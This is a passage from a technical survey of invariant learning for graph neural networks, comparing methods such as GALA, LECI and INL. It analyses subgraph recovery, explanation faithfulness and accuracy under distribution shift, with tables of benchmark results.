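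where $g$ extracts a subgraph $\hat G_c$ of limited size, $f_c$ predicts the label from it, and $I$ is mutual information. $\hat G_c^p$ and $\hat G_c^n$ are subgraphs from the correctly and incorrectly classified graphs.

GALA works only if its assistant model is prone to spurious patterns. If the invariant subgraph is the stronger pattern, an assistant that learned only that pattern would split the graphs by it, and GALA would discard the invariant subgraph. Chen, Bian and colleagues expect the assistant to learn both patterns in that case. They prove that GALA finds the invariant subgraph under the two assumptions, provided that the variant subgraphs in one group are also uninformative about those in the other once the label is known. We cannot confirm from the pooled data that the assistant has produced a suitable split.

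### GALA's results and the role of the validation data

The GALA experiments used two-piece graphs with three classes. A piece of strength 0.7 follows the label with probability 0.7 and is otherwise chosen at random, so it matches the label in about 80% of graphs. At test time, the variant piece had a strength of 0.33. The table gives test accuracy in percent. MoleOOD infers environments for molecules, and the oracle serves as the reference for the best attainable accuracy.

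| Method | Invariant 0.8, variant 0.6 | Invariant 0.8, variant 0.7 | Invariant 0.8, variant 0.9 | Invariant 0.7, variant 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.33 | 75.65 | 51.37 | 42.73 |
| Ordinary training with a subgraph extractor | 83.84 | 83.05 | 53.37 | 38.28 |
| GREA | 82.86 | 82.72 | 50.34 | 39.01 |
| MoleOOD | 49.93 | 49.85 | 38.49 | 34.81 |
| GIL | 83.51 | 82.67 | 51.76 | 40.07 |
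| CIGA | 84.03 | 83.21 | 57.87 | 43.62 |
| GALA | 84.27 | 83.65 | 76.42 | 72.50 |
| Oracle | 84.73 | 85.42 | 84.28 | 78.38 |

In the hardest setting, where the variant piece is much stronger than the invariant one, GALA is nearly 30 points ahead of ordinary training, while the other methods are at most one point ahead. GIL, the graph-level predecessor of INL, scores about the same throughout as ordinary training with a subgraph extractor, so its inferred environments seem to have added nothing, even in the two easier settings.

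GALA chose the stronger piece when the strengths were 0.8 and 0.7, and the weaker piece when they were 0.8 and 0.9. The pooled data alone cannot justify both choices, so the method must have had other information, probably from the validation set, the separate data used to choose a model's settings. Chen, Bian and colleagues made the variant piece weaker by 0.2 there than in the training data, down to a minimum of one third, to help choose models for shifted data. This makes the validation set a second environment with a known label. Using it to choose settings matters because GALA's accuracy in the hardest case fell a lot when they set the weight of its matching term to zero, or stopped repeating the graphs in the smaller group. The validation set cannot explain GALA's whole lead, though, because the other methods also had access to it.

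The same concern applies to the largest gain Chen, Bian and colleagues report on their other datasets. On graphs made from images of coloured digits, GALA reached 68.94%, against 21.56% for ordinary training. Colour disagreed with the label in 15% of the training images and shape in 25%, as in the pooled example from Lin and colleagues. In both the validation and the test images, colour disagreed with the label 90% of the time. They did not test the reverse case, where colour is invariant, and EIIL failed in that case.

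Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025) reran GALA on the two-piece graphs in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*. In the hardest setting it reached 64.44%, with a standard deviation of 4.83, against 42.09% for ordinary training. The advantage is smaller than in the original experiment but still large. Their method, RIG, keeps GALA's assistant and adds a term for redundant information, which is the information about the label that both estimated subgraphs contain. RIG reached 65.56%, too close to GALA's result to count as an improvement.

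The evidence from molecules is weaker. In Chen, Bian and colleagues' experiments, GALA beat ordinary training by 0.8 to 3.8 points on six datasets about how strongly drug candidates bind to proteins. GALA's gain on one of these datasets was 1.1 points, but ordinary training's score on that dataset differed by about seven points between their experiments (76.42) and those of Halder and colleagues (69.34).

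### What else could supply the missing information

Another option is to assume that the variant subgraph is much larger than the invariant one. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* because, they argue, nobody usually knows in advance how strongly the variant part correlates with the label. The assumption is plausible for a molecule whose properties depend on a small functional group. Their method, EQuAD, first trains a network without labels to summarise the whole graph. Under this assumption, the summary captures mainly the variant part. EQuAD then trains a predictor that avoids what the summary contains. There is no obvious reason to expect the same size difference in a paper's ego-graph.

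Qiu and colleagues assume that the invariant subgraph's distribution changes least. This assumption does not help with two-piece graphs, because every environment has equal numbers of houses and cycles, and equal numbers of grids and hexagons. Each piece therefore has the same distribution in every environment, and only the relation between the variant piece and the label changes.

Lin and colleagues recommend using an auxiliary variable $Z$, which is extra information recorded with each example, such as its time or location. Their method, ZIN, groups examples based on $Z$. Yang and colleagues later used the same objective in HEI, with groups based on neighbour patterns instead. Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN needs two conditions, which HEI also needs. The first is that no grouping based on $Z$ adds information about the label once the invariant features are known.

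Lin and colleagues saw the effect of the first condition when they classified land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the test region. Ordinary training reached 58.31%, ZIN with climate variables 62.50% and ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.06%. They attribute the lower result with climate variables to the information that climate carries about land cover. For a citation network, publication year is a natural choice of $Z$, but it meets the condition only if moderators apply the subject categories the same way every year.

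With environment labels, a method does not have to assume whether the invariant or the variant part correlates more strongly with the target. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* argues that neither assumption is safe, and uses the environment labels that benchmarks supply. How a method uses the labels also matters. The paper's method, LECI, reached 84.56% on the Motif graphs with new base graphs, against 55.99% for INL's penalty with the same labels and the same kind of subgraph extractor.

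Later work on data without edges shows that some ambiguity remains even when the environments are known. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) studies which sets of features keep the same relation to the label across environments. It lists two assumptions, both necessary for finding the label's direct causes. If one fails, a set with this property can omit some of the causes, and if the other fails, it can include effects of the label. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds that variant features must not exactly compensate for an invariant feature that the model leaves out.

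### Whether edges help for node labels

All 12 of Chen, Bian and colleagues' datasets assign one label to a whole graph. They write that their results also apply to node classification in the setting of Wu and colleagues, where each node's ego-graph and label form one sample. The impossibility result carries over in the worst case, because if no two ego-graphs overlap, a large graph is a collection of separate samples, and the invariant and variant parts can swap roles as before.

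In a real graph, though, nodes are linked, and the links may show which nodes share an environment. Suppose a pattern in papers' abstracts disagrees with the label for 20% of papers in every period, while a citation index disagrees for 10% of papers in an early period and 30% in a late one. We couldn't tell which pattern is invariant by looking at one paper at a time, but we can also count the linked pairs in which a pattern disagrees with the label for both papers.

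| Share of citations within the same period | Abstract wrong for both papers | Citation index wrong for both papers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

For the first row, we assume that the citations within a period divide equally between the two periods. Then both papers are early in 45% of the pairs, and the index is wrong for both in 1% of these. Both papers are late in another 45%, where the rate is 9%, and the remaining 10% cross between periods, where the rate is 3%. The average is 4.8%. Among 10,000 citations, we would expect the index to be wrong for both papers in 480 pairs and the abstract to be wrong for both in 400. If the pairs were independent, that difference would be about four times the variation expected by chance. If the two patterns swapped roles, the excess would appear for the abstract instead, so we can identify the variant pattern from the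 links even though we cannot identify it from the papers taken one by one.

This works only if links are more common within environments than between them, a form of homophily in which linked nodes share an environment and not just a label. When half the citations cross between periods, as in the second row, the excess disappears. INL's clustering of the variant edges depends on the same assumption.

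The count also requires that the invariant pattern's errors are unrelated between linked papers, which could easily be false. For example, a group of operating systems researchers who cite one another and write in the vocabulary of machine learning would produce an excess for the abstract too. Links can also follow the label more closely than the environment, and Lin and colleagues prove that groups determined by the label violate their first condition. Edges therefore add evidence that separate graphs lack, but a method can use it only by assuming something about why nodes link.

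Existing node-level methods make different assumptions to separate the two parts. HEI groups nodes by their neighbour patterns. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* justifies CIA-LRA's restriction to nearby nodes by observing that variant features tend to change more than invariant ones within a small area of the graph. But if densely linked nodes share an environment, as INL assumes, most pairs of nearby nodes come from the same environment, and comparing them reveals little about what changes between environments.

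## Whether learned masks find the right edges and features

Even when the data contain enough information to separate the invariant part from the variant part, training may not find the split. Evaluating a method like INL means checking both recovery (whether the mask gives the truly invariant edges and features higher weights than the variant ones) and faithfulness (whether the predictor depends only on what the mask keeps).

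A mask can pass only one of the two checks, which are whether it ranks invariant edges above variant ones and whether the predictor relies only on the edges it keeps. If a mask gives every invariant edge a weight of 0.51 and every variant edge 0.49, the ranking is perfect, but the predictor still weights the variant edges almost as heavily as the invariant ones. Another predictor might use only the edges its mask keeps, but all of those edges could be variant.

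### Recovery on the synthetic Citeseer graph

We can measure how well masks recover the variant and invariant parts only when we know the true split, so Li and colleagues tested this on their synthetic Citeseer graphs, where half of the edges and half of the features are variant. The parameter $r$ is the probability that a node belongs to its class's preferred environment. It is 1/3 when class and environment are unrelated, and higher when the spurious correlation is stronger.

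The measure is ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that the mask gives a random invariant edge a higher weight than a random variant one. Random weights score 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. For example, if two invariant edges have weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and a variant edge has 0.27, the mask ranks one of the two invariant-variant pairs correctly and scores 50%.

| | $r = 1/3$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ |
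|---|---|---|---|
| INL, features | 68.0 ± 2.2 | 69.2 ± 2.1 | 70.2 ± 2.5 |
| GNNExplainer, features | 61.8 ± 2.4 | 50.2 ± 3.1 | 40.9 ± 4.2 |
| INL, edges | 78.7 ± 3.1 | 79.1 ± 3.2 | 80.5 ± 3.1 |
| GNNExplainer, edges | 77.3 ± 3.9 | 67.1 ± 4.2 | 51.9 ± 7.1 |

INL's recovery scores rose by about two points as the spurious correlation strengthened, which is less than the variation between runs. Its accuracy fell by 5.7 points over the same range, even though recovery stayed roughly steady.

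The scores are well above chance, but the masks still make many errors. At 80%, the mask ranks one pair of edges in five the wrong way round, and at 70% it ranks three pairs of features in ten the wrong way round. If the weights of invariant and variant edges follow bell curves of equal width, about 28% of the edges in the higher-weighted half are variant. The same calculation for features gives 36%. With other distributions of weights and an edge score of 80%, the share of variant edges in that half could be anywhere from 11% to 45%. INL passes every edge to the predictor with its weight instead of discarding the lower half, so these errors give some variant edges too much weight and some invariant ones too little.

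A perfect score may be impossible on these graphs. The randomly initialised network that produced the labels probably gave some of the original features almost no influence. Dropping such a feature would barely increase the prediction loss, but the test still counts it as invariant.

### What GNNExplainer's falling scores mean

For a single prediction of a trained network, GNNExplainer looks for a small subgraph and a small set of features that account for the result. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as a pioneering method that works with any graph network. Explainers of this kind usually solve

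$$\min_M \; \text{difference}\big(f(G),\, f(M \odot G)\big) + \lambda\, \text{size}(M)$$

where $f$ is the trained network, $G$ the graph and $M$ a mask of weights between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the prediction on the masked graph close to the original one, and the second pushes the weights towards zero. The edges that still have high weights at the end are the explanation.

Li and colleagues applied GNNExplainer to networks after ordinary training. At $r = 0.7$, its feature score was 41%, which means that it ranked variant features above invariant ones more often than not. They conclude that spurious correlations easily affect its masks. But ordinary training makes a network rely on variant features, and a good explainer should reveal that reliance, so the low score may reflect an accurate explanation of a bad predictor. The comparison shows that INL's masks identify the invariant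 part better than GNNExplainer's masks for an ordinarily trained network, but not that INL explains its own predictions better than GNNExplainer would. Running GNNExplainer on INL's predictor would have tested that.

The explainer itself could also be making errors. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, point out that the network was trained on graphs whose edges are either present or absent, but the explainer feeds it graphs with fractional edge weights. They tested a GCN on graphs made of a random base graph with either a house or a cycle attached, and it was accurate only when all the edge weights were near 1. In one example, it misclassified a graph when the edges of the house or cycle had weight 0.9 and the rest had 0.3, even though that weighting should make the answer more obvious. The gradients that guide the explainer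 are computed on such inputs, so they may be unreliable.

### What the ogbn-arxiv picture can establish

Nobody knows the true split in real graphs, so Li and colleagues instead give a picture of the edges around the artificial intelligence paper from ogbn-arxiv. Its invariant edges stay within its subject, while its variant edges lead to famous papers of the same year from other subjects. The picture shows only the five edges that the masks selected most strongly. INL assigns this paper and the information retrieval paper that cites the same famous work to the same inferred environment.

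The picture shows that the masks treat edges differently and that the result looks as intended for at least one paper, but it is weak evidence about the other 169,342. On average, 63.5% of a paper's neighbours in this graph share its subject, so five neighbours picked at random would all share it about one time in ten. Random picks would give five same-subject neighbours on the invariant side and five other-subject neighbours on the variant side for about one paper in 1,500, or more than 100 papers in the graph. The matching years and high citation counts make a chance match less likely, but an author choosing an example can look for those too.

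The mask could also favour same-subject edges because the dot product gives more weight to links between similar nodes, whether or not those links have a stable relation to the label over time. A stronger test would compute the share of high-weight edges that lead to the same subject across all test papers, compare it with 63.5%, and check whether those edges' relation to the label changes less from period to period.

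### How discarded information reaches the predictor

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) study networks in which a detector selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts from it. INL has this structure. They call a subgraph strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph can alter the prediction, strictly necessary if every change to the subgraph alters it, and strictly faithful if both hold.

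For resistance to distribution shifts, sufficiency matters most. Even if the detector finds exactly the invariant subgraph, the prediction is provably not invariant unless that subgraph is also strictly sufficient. Otherwise some change to the variant part still changes the output.

Variant information can get through a soft mask because a sigmoid never outputs exactly zero, so INL keeps part of every variant edge. Suppose a node has four variant neighbours, and the network takes a weighted average of the node and its neighbours, with weight 1 on the node itself. Without a mask, each neighbour also has weight 1, and together they supply 4/5, or 80%, of the average. If the mask cuts each edge weight tenfold, to 0.1, the neighbours still supply 0.4/1.4, or 29%, so their share falls by less than two thirds.

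Information can also leak through the detector, because it reads the whole ego-graph before it sets any weights. Suppose a paper has one invariant citation and several variant ones. The detector could use the variant citations to guess the paper's topic, then give the invariant citation a weight of 0.9 for machine learning and 0.6 for operating systems. The classifier can learn to predict the label from that weight, so the variant citations would determine the prediction even if their own weights were exactly zero.

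Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, report that the subgraphs graph neural networks output as explanations can be completely unrelated to how the networks infer labels. Someone can plant such explanations, for example to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, but they also arise in ordinary training.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues list four design choices that reduce leakage:

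- The classifier should read the raw features, because the detector's vectors already mix in information from the whole graph.
- The detector should give discarded edges a weight of exactly zero.
- Message passing should stay between neighbours, without shortcuts that connect distant nodes.
- In graph classification, the final pooling should cover only the selected subgraph.

INL satisfies the first and third conditions but fails the second, and the fourth does not apply to node labels. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues note that meeting all four would still not be enough, because a detector that picks a different subgraph when irrelevant edges change can alter the prediction even if the classifier is perfectly designed.

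One of their theorems covers node classification. If a network has no detector and never maps different neighbourhoods to the same vector, the only strictly faithful explanation of a prediction is the node's complete ego-graph. A GCN does not meet the second condition, since averaging can give the same result for different neighbourhoods. But INL's soft masks leave every edge in place, so the theorem suggests that its predictor generally depends on more than the subgraph with the highest mask weights.

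### Faithfulness in experiments on whole graphs

All the experiments in these studies of faithfulness use graph classification rather than node classification, so their results apply to INL only to the extent that the same mechanisms operate there.

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* by Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) introduced a useful baseline for explanations, a random subgraph of the same size. They measured how often a prediction switches between right and wrong when the network receives only the subgraph. A model called PIGNN classified every graph correctly in a synthetic dataset of houses and cycles, but it got 59% wrong when given only its own explanations and 50% wrong when given random subgraphs. It did much better on a set of molecules, where 7% of predictions switched with its explanations and 20% with random subgraphs. None of the four models tested was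 consistently faithful across datasets.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues tested whether their design choices improve faithfulness. They score faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, each estimated from many edited versions of the graph, and higher scores are better. The table shows results on shifted test data for Motif graphs and for coloured digits turned into graphs. Of the three methods, only LECI uses environment labels.

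| Model | Motif accuracy | Motif faithfulness | Digits accuracy | Digits faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | 85 | 58 | 26 | 48 |
| LECI, with every missing design choice | 79 | 55 | 75 | 61 |
| CIGA | 46 | 38 | 23 | 36 |
| CIGA, with every missing design choice | 47 | 39 | 23 | 50 |
| GSAT | 75 | 58 | 25 | 48 |
| GSAT, with zero weights only | 86 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| GSAT, with every missing design choice | 64 | 47 | 17 | 51 |

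The benefit was largest on the digit graphs, where LECI's accuracy nearly tripled as its faithfulness rose. CIGA became much more faithful on the same graphs without becoming more accurate. A faithful predictor with a badly chosen subgraph is still wrong, and on the Motif graphs the subgraphs from CIGA and GSAT overlapped the true pattern by only about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Zero weights can harm training. In a separate experiment, they lowered GSAT's accuracy on Motif test graphs from 92% to 53%, which Azzolin, Longa and colleagues attribute to gradient descent having difficulty with exact zeros. Another model, RAGE, was about as accurate or more accurate with zero weights. INL's soft masks therefore avoid an optimisation problem but allow some leakage.

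They also derived a bound on how much a model's fit can differ between familiar and shifted data. The bound grows when the detector misses the invariant subgraph and when the subgraph is not sufficient. Across three methods on three versions of the Motif data, a combined score for recovery and faithfulness had a correlation of −0.83 with the gap in the probability of the correct label and −0.74 with the gap in accuracy. These correlations fit the theory but rest on very few points, and the combined score does not show how much faithfulness contributes by itself.

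Which method scores highest also depends on the test. When edits to the unselected part could include replacing it with material from another graph, CIGA had the highest sufficiency score on shifted Motif graphs, 85 against 83 for LECI. When the edits only deleted edges, LECI led 88 to 86.

A test of necessity that deletes all of an explanation's edges at once can fail to penalise irrelevant edges. For example, if a one-layer network predicts the label of the node at one end of a chain, only the first edge can matter, yet an explanation containing just that edge gets the same score as one containing the entire chain. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues instead delete a fixed number of edges, set from the average size of the graphs in the dataset. For GSAT, their test gave a score of 54 when the explanation held the top 30% of edges and 34 when it held the top 90%, while a standard measure gave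 18 and 21.

High necessity is not always desirable, though. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra et al., 2025) proves that the smallest subgraph that preserves a prediction can have a faithfulness of zero. If a classifier checks only whether a graph has any edges, one edge is enough to explain a positive answer. Deleting that edge doesn't change the answer if others remain, so its necessity is zero. Similarly, if a paper had ten citations, each sufficient to identify its subject, a mask that kept only one would represent the evidence in the full graph poorly, but the prediction could still be invariant.

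### Soft weights and sampled subgraphs

*How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) questions what a soft mask represents. In many methods, a weight of 0.5 means a 50% chance that the edge belongs to the subgraph. The correct prediction is then the average over all possible subgraphs, but in practice the network makes one prediction from a single graph with fractional edge weights.

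Fractional edge weights and sampled subgraphs give different results when a message uses the same edge twice. In a two-layer network, part of a node's information goes out to a neighbour and comes back. With an edge weight of 0.5, this part shrinks to $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If the edge is instead sampled with probability 0.5, this part returns at full strength half the time, so its average is 0.5. Chen, Bian and colleagues prove that a linear network with more than one layer cannot match the average over subgraphs by using fractional weights.

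They then measured how much GSAT's predictions change when random edge weights replace the learned ones. If the prediction depends on the selected subgraph, the change should be large. On two datasets, GSAT's change was two to three times smaller than that of a version that averaged over sampled subgraphs. Their method, GMT, either samples subgraphs during training or applies the edge weights in only one round of message passing.

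Their experiments on Spurious-Motif graphs measure both recovery and accuracy. The parameter $b$ sets how strongly a variant base graph correlates with the label in training. All the models below use the same type of graph network.

| Method | Edge recovery, $b = 0.5$ | Accuracy, $b = 0.5$ | Edge recovery, $b = 0.9$ | Accuracy, $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 39.9 | – | 38.6 |
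| GNNExplainer | 62.6 | – | 58.9 | – |
| IB-Subgraph | 57.3 | 54.4 | 47.3 | 46.2 |
| DIR | 78.2 | 45.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| GSAT | 74.5 | 47.5 | 65.3 | 45.4 |
| GMT, one weighted round | 76.1 | 47.7 | 80.6 | 46.2 |
| GMT, sampled subgraphs | 85.5 | 60.1 | 73.5 | 55.8 |

Better recovery does not reliably mean better accuracy. IB-Subgraph, which limits how much information the subgraph contains, recovered edges little better than chance at $b = 0.5$, yet it was nine points more accurate than DIR, which recovered them far better. IB-Subgraph's recovery score had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. At $b = 0.9$, the version of GMT with the best recovery was almost ten points less accurate than the version that samples. So we can't tell from INL's 80% score on edges how much of its accuracy comes from finding the right edges.

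The criticism of soft weights applies less directly to INL, which defines its weights as shares of an edge rather than probabilities. It does apply if someone later thresholds those weights and presents the resulting subgraph as the one the predictor used.

### Masks that change on a second reading

A faithful detector should give a similar result when it is run again on its own output. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, ran four self-explaining models on whole graphs, multiplied each graph's edges by the resulting weights, and ran the models again. Some of the weights changed. On synthetic graphs where the edges that determine the label are known, those edges kept stable weights, and the changes were mostly among a subset of the unimportant edges.

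The immediate cause is message passing. The detector computes an edge's weight from the vectors of its two nodes, and those vectors depend on the surrounding edges, so masking those edges changes the weight. Tai, Liu and colleagues hypothesise that a trained detector's hidden states identify some edges as important or unimportant from the edges' own properties, while the weights of the remaining edges follow their surroundings. They do not observe these states directly, but they found that changes in an edge's weight correlate with changes in the weights around it, and that this correlation was at first stronger for unimportant edges. As they strengthened the penalty on subgraph size, the weights of important edges also became sensitive to their surroundings, and accuracy fell from about 95–97% to 81%.

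They use the changes to correct the mask. If an edge's weight is $m_1$ on the first pass and $m_2$ on the second, the corrected weight is

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,|m_1 - m_2|)\, m_1\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\eta = 1$, an edge that goes from 0.90 to 0.60 ends at 0.63, while an edge that goes from 0.80 to 0.78 ends at 0.78, so the stable edge now ranks higher. This improved edge recovery in all 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 3.9 points, although several gains were below half a point. It needs one extra pass and adds about 4–6% to the computation.

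INL would be easy to test in the same way, by feeding its invariant subgraph back into the mask network. Large changes in the edge weights would show that they depend on edges the mask marked as variant. Small changes would be less informative, because the mask network can be consistently wrong. If it has learned in ordinary training that citing a famous survey indicates a machine learning paper, those citations may keep high weights on every pass. The correction removes noise from a mask, but it cannot distinguish a mask that consistently favours invariant edges from one that consistently favours variant edges.

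### Scoring explanations by generalisation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a measure that needs no true subgraph to compare with. If an explanation marks the real causes of the label, they argue, a network trained to rely on it should do better on shifted data. Their Explanation Generalization Score (EGS) is

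$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{guided accuracy} - \text{ordinary accuracy}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}} \times 100\%$$

with both accuracies measured on shifted graphs. The guided network has an extra penalty that pushes its sensitivity to the unmarked nodes towards zero. If ordinary training reaches 80% and guided training 84%, the explanation scores 5%.

One study trained 11,200 models on two synthetic and two molecular datasets, using four types of graph network and shifts in properties such as molecular weight. Each model was trained on one of four ranges of a property and tested on the other three. With the true subgraph as the guide and a graph attention network, EGS was positive in all 32 of the main comparisons, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%. Masks from eight explainers generally scored lower.

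The reported scores are biased upwards because Zhang and colleagues give the maximum over the three unfamiliar ranges. If guidance had no effect and each range were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, the maximum would be positive seven times in eight, or for about 28 of the 32 scores. All 32 are positive, which is better than chance, but the bias makes the sizes of the gains hard to interpret.

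The score also depends on factors other than the explanation. On the synthetic triangle graphs, many explainers scored exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues turn an explainer's output into one common pattern and mark every place where it occurs. On these graphs, the pattern often shrank to a three-node path, which occurs nearly everywhere. This left no nodes unmarked, so guided training was the same as ordinary training. In one molecular dataset, even the expert-annotated subgraph had a negative score in two ranges when the network was a GIN, which sums the vectors of each node's neighbours.

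The main weakness of this test is that better generalisation would not show that an explanation had found the true causes, even if true causes always improved generalisation. Suppose a variant fragment correlates with the label in both light and heavy molecules, but not in molecules from another laboratory. Guiding a network towards that fragment could raise accuracy across every range of molecular weight. The test would then count the fragment as causal, because it did not include molecules from another laboratory. A correct explanation can also score zero if ordinary training already leads the network to use the right subgraph.

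EGS doesn't measure faithfulness either. An explainer that accurately reports a network's reliance on variant features would give bad guidance and score low, as GNNExplainer probably would on the hardest Citeseer graph. Zhang and colleagues' procedure also suits labels that depend on a recurring pattern, and the ego-graphs of papers have no obvious equivalent of a triangle or a chemical group. For INL, one could instead train a new network on only the highest-weighted edges and compare it with one trained on an equal number of random edges. That would still require labelled nodes from a shifted environment, and using the result to choose between masks would require another environment for the final test.

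## Accuracy under shifts in time, species, degree and features

Finding the right edges is useful only if the model then stays accurate on nodes unlike its training nodes. Li and colleagues measured INL's accuracy on two graphs with shifts they created and two real graphs, where the shifts come from publication dates and species.

### Graphs with a built-in shift

The synthetic graphs start from Citeseer and from Amazon-Photo, a graph of 7,650 photo products whose edges join products that customers buy together. Li and colleagues add a variant part to each graph in four steps:

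1. A two-layer GCN with random weights reads the original features and edges and gives every node a new label. The original graph therefore determines the labels.
2. Each node joins one of three environments. It joins its class's preferred environment with probability $r$ and each of the others with probability $(1-r)/2$. Citeseer has six classes, so two classes share each preferred environment.
3. A second small network turns each node's label and environment into new features, as many as the node already has. These are the variant features.
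4. Pairs of unlinked nodes with the most similar variant features get a new edge, until the graph has as many variant edges as original ones.

When $r$ is 1/3, environment and class are unrelated. The test graphs always have an $r$ of 1/3, while the training graphs have an $r$ of 1/3, 0.5 or 0.7. Every method used a GCN. The table shows average accuracy in percent over ten runs. The best competitor in each column is the highest-scoring of five other methods.

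| | Citeseer, $r = 1/3$ | Citeseer, $r = 0.5$ | Citeseer, $r = 0.7$ | Photo, $r = 1/3$ | Photo, $r = 0.5$ | Photo, $r = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.09 | 45.36 | 40.09 | 48.26 | 47.91 | 39.23 |
| Best competitor | 55.71 | 47.42 | 44.87 | 53.75 | 51.03 | 42.23 |
| INL | 60.48 | 56.74 | 54.78 | 55.86 | 55.07 | 46.90 |
| INL's lead over ordinary training | 13.39 | 11.38 | 14.69 | 7.60 | 7.16 | 7.67 |
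| INL's lead over the best competitor | 4.77 | 9.32 | 9.91 | 2.11 | 4.04 | 4.67 |

INL's lead over the best competitor on Citeseer, GIL, doubles as the spurious correlation strengthens (last row). Li and colleagues emphasise this as a sign of INL's ability to generalise, but it partly reflects GIL's large drop in accuracy. GIL lost 10.84 points between the weakest and strongest settings, more than the 7.00 points that ordinary training lost.

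INL's lead over ordinary training hardly changes as the test distribution moves away from the training distribution. On Citeseer the lead is 13.39 points when the two distributions match and 14.69 when they differ most. This increase of 1.30 points has a standard error of about 1.5 across runs. On Amazon-Photo the lead increases by 0.07 points. About nine tenths of INL's gain on Citeseer, and practically all of it on Amazon-Photo, is present without a shift, so we can't attribute the gain mainly to removing spurious correlations.

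Li and colleagues say that learning invariant subgraphs also helps when there is no shift. One plausible reason is that half the edges and half the features are noise that played no part in producing the labels. A GCN averages over all of them, while masks can give some of them less weight. GIL also selects subgraphs, and it beat ordinary training by 8.62 points on Citeseer at $r = 1/3$. A graph attention network might get some of the same benefit from ordinary training, but the synthetic experiments used only a GCN.

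The scores at $r = 1/3$ are puzzling, though. Taken literally, the recipe gives Citeseer at most 18 sets of variant features, one for each pair of class and environment. If training and test graphs used the same features, a network could often predict the label directly from them, yet ordinary training reached only 47.09%. Perhaps the random network gives different classes nearly the same features, or the recipe has some randomness that the description omits. Or the test graph's variant features may come from a freshly initialised network. Training and test data would then differ even at $r = 1/3$, and some of INL's lead there would come from resisting a shift after all. The ablations also slightly support INL, since removing either mask reduced accuracy more as $r$ rose.

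### Later papers and unseen species

For ogbn-arxiv, Li and colleagues trained on papers from before 2011, validated on papers from 2011–2014 and tested on three later periods. For ogbn-proteins, where the task is to predict whether a protein has certain functions and the score is ROC-AUC, they trained on proteins from four species, validated on a fifth and tested on three others. Test nodes were absent during training, which is stricter than the usual practice of training on the whole graph with the test labels hidden.

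| Network and training | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, ordinary | 45.24 | 42.25 | 38.75 | 66.44 | 64.18 | 57.61 |
| GraphSAGE, best competitor | 47.92 | 45.78 | 41.61 | 67.43 | 66.54 | 57.87 |
| GraphSAGE, INL | 49.43 | 49.19 | 46.34 | 72.20 | 69.47 | 61.07 |
| GAT, ordinary | 45.94 | 43.52 | 40.42 | 66.34 | 64.35 | 57.83 |
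| GAT, best competitor | 47.70 | 45.69 | 42.04 | 66.35 | 67.12 | 57.95 |
| GAT, INL | 50.37 | 49.12 | 45.35 | 73.89 | 71.42 | 60.36 |

INL scored highest in every column. The GraphSAGE result on arXiv is the best evidence that it resists shifts and isn't just more accurate overall. Ordinary training lost 6.49 points between the first and last test periods and INL lost 3.09, so INL's lead grew from 4.19 to 7.59 points. With GAT the losses were similar, 5.52 points for ordinary training and 5.02 for INL. On the proteins, INL's lead was smallest for the third species, where every method scored worst. Li and colleagues give no scores for new papers from the training period or new proteins from the training species, so we can't tell how much of the lead exists without a shift, as we could on the synthetic graphs.

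All of these arXiv scores are low. A GCN trained on papers up to 2017 labels 71.7% of the papers from 2019 onwards correctly, while INL, trained on papers from before 2011, reaches 46.34% on papers from 2018–2020. The test periods and setups are not identical, but the difference is so large that labelling some recent papers would probably help a user far more than any of these training methods. CaNet scores 56–59% on the same three test periods, but it was trained on papers up to 2014, so its scores are little evidence of whether it is better than INL.

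All of INL's scores here come from Li and colleagues' own experiments. None of the benchmarks and evaluations described below reran it.

### Covariate and concept shifts in GOOD

Each of INL's real datasets has one shift, and nobody controlled what kind it was. Gui and colleagues designed the GOOD benchmark so that one property of a graph, such as publication year, could produce both a covariate shift and a concept shift. The benchmark's node-level part has five graphs and seven choices of property.

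Researchers create a covariate shift by training and testing on different ranges of a property that should have no bearing on the label. They create a concept shift by choosing which nodes to include so that the property correlates with the label.

Suppose a graph has 1,000 machine learning papers and 1,000 operating systems papers, and half the papers in each subject have many links. To correlate having many links with machine learning, one could keep each well-linked machine learning paper with probability 0.9 and each well-linked operating systems paper with probability 0.1, and do the reverse for papers with few links. About 500 well-linked papers remain, of which about 450 are about machine learning. In the test set, the correlation between links and subject is different. The training set contains several such samples with slightly different rates, which serve as the environments for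 methods that need environment labels.

The table gives scores out of 100 for an ordinarily trained GCN. Familiar nodes are new nodes from the same groups as the training nodes.

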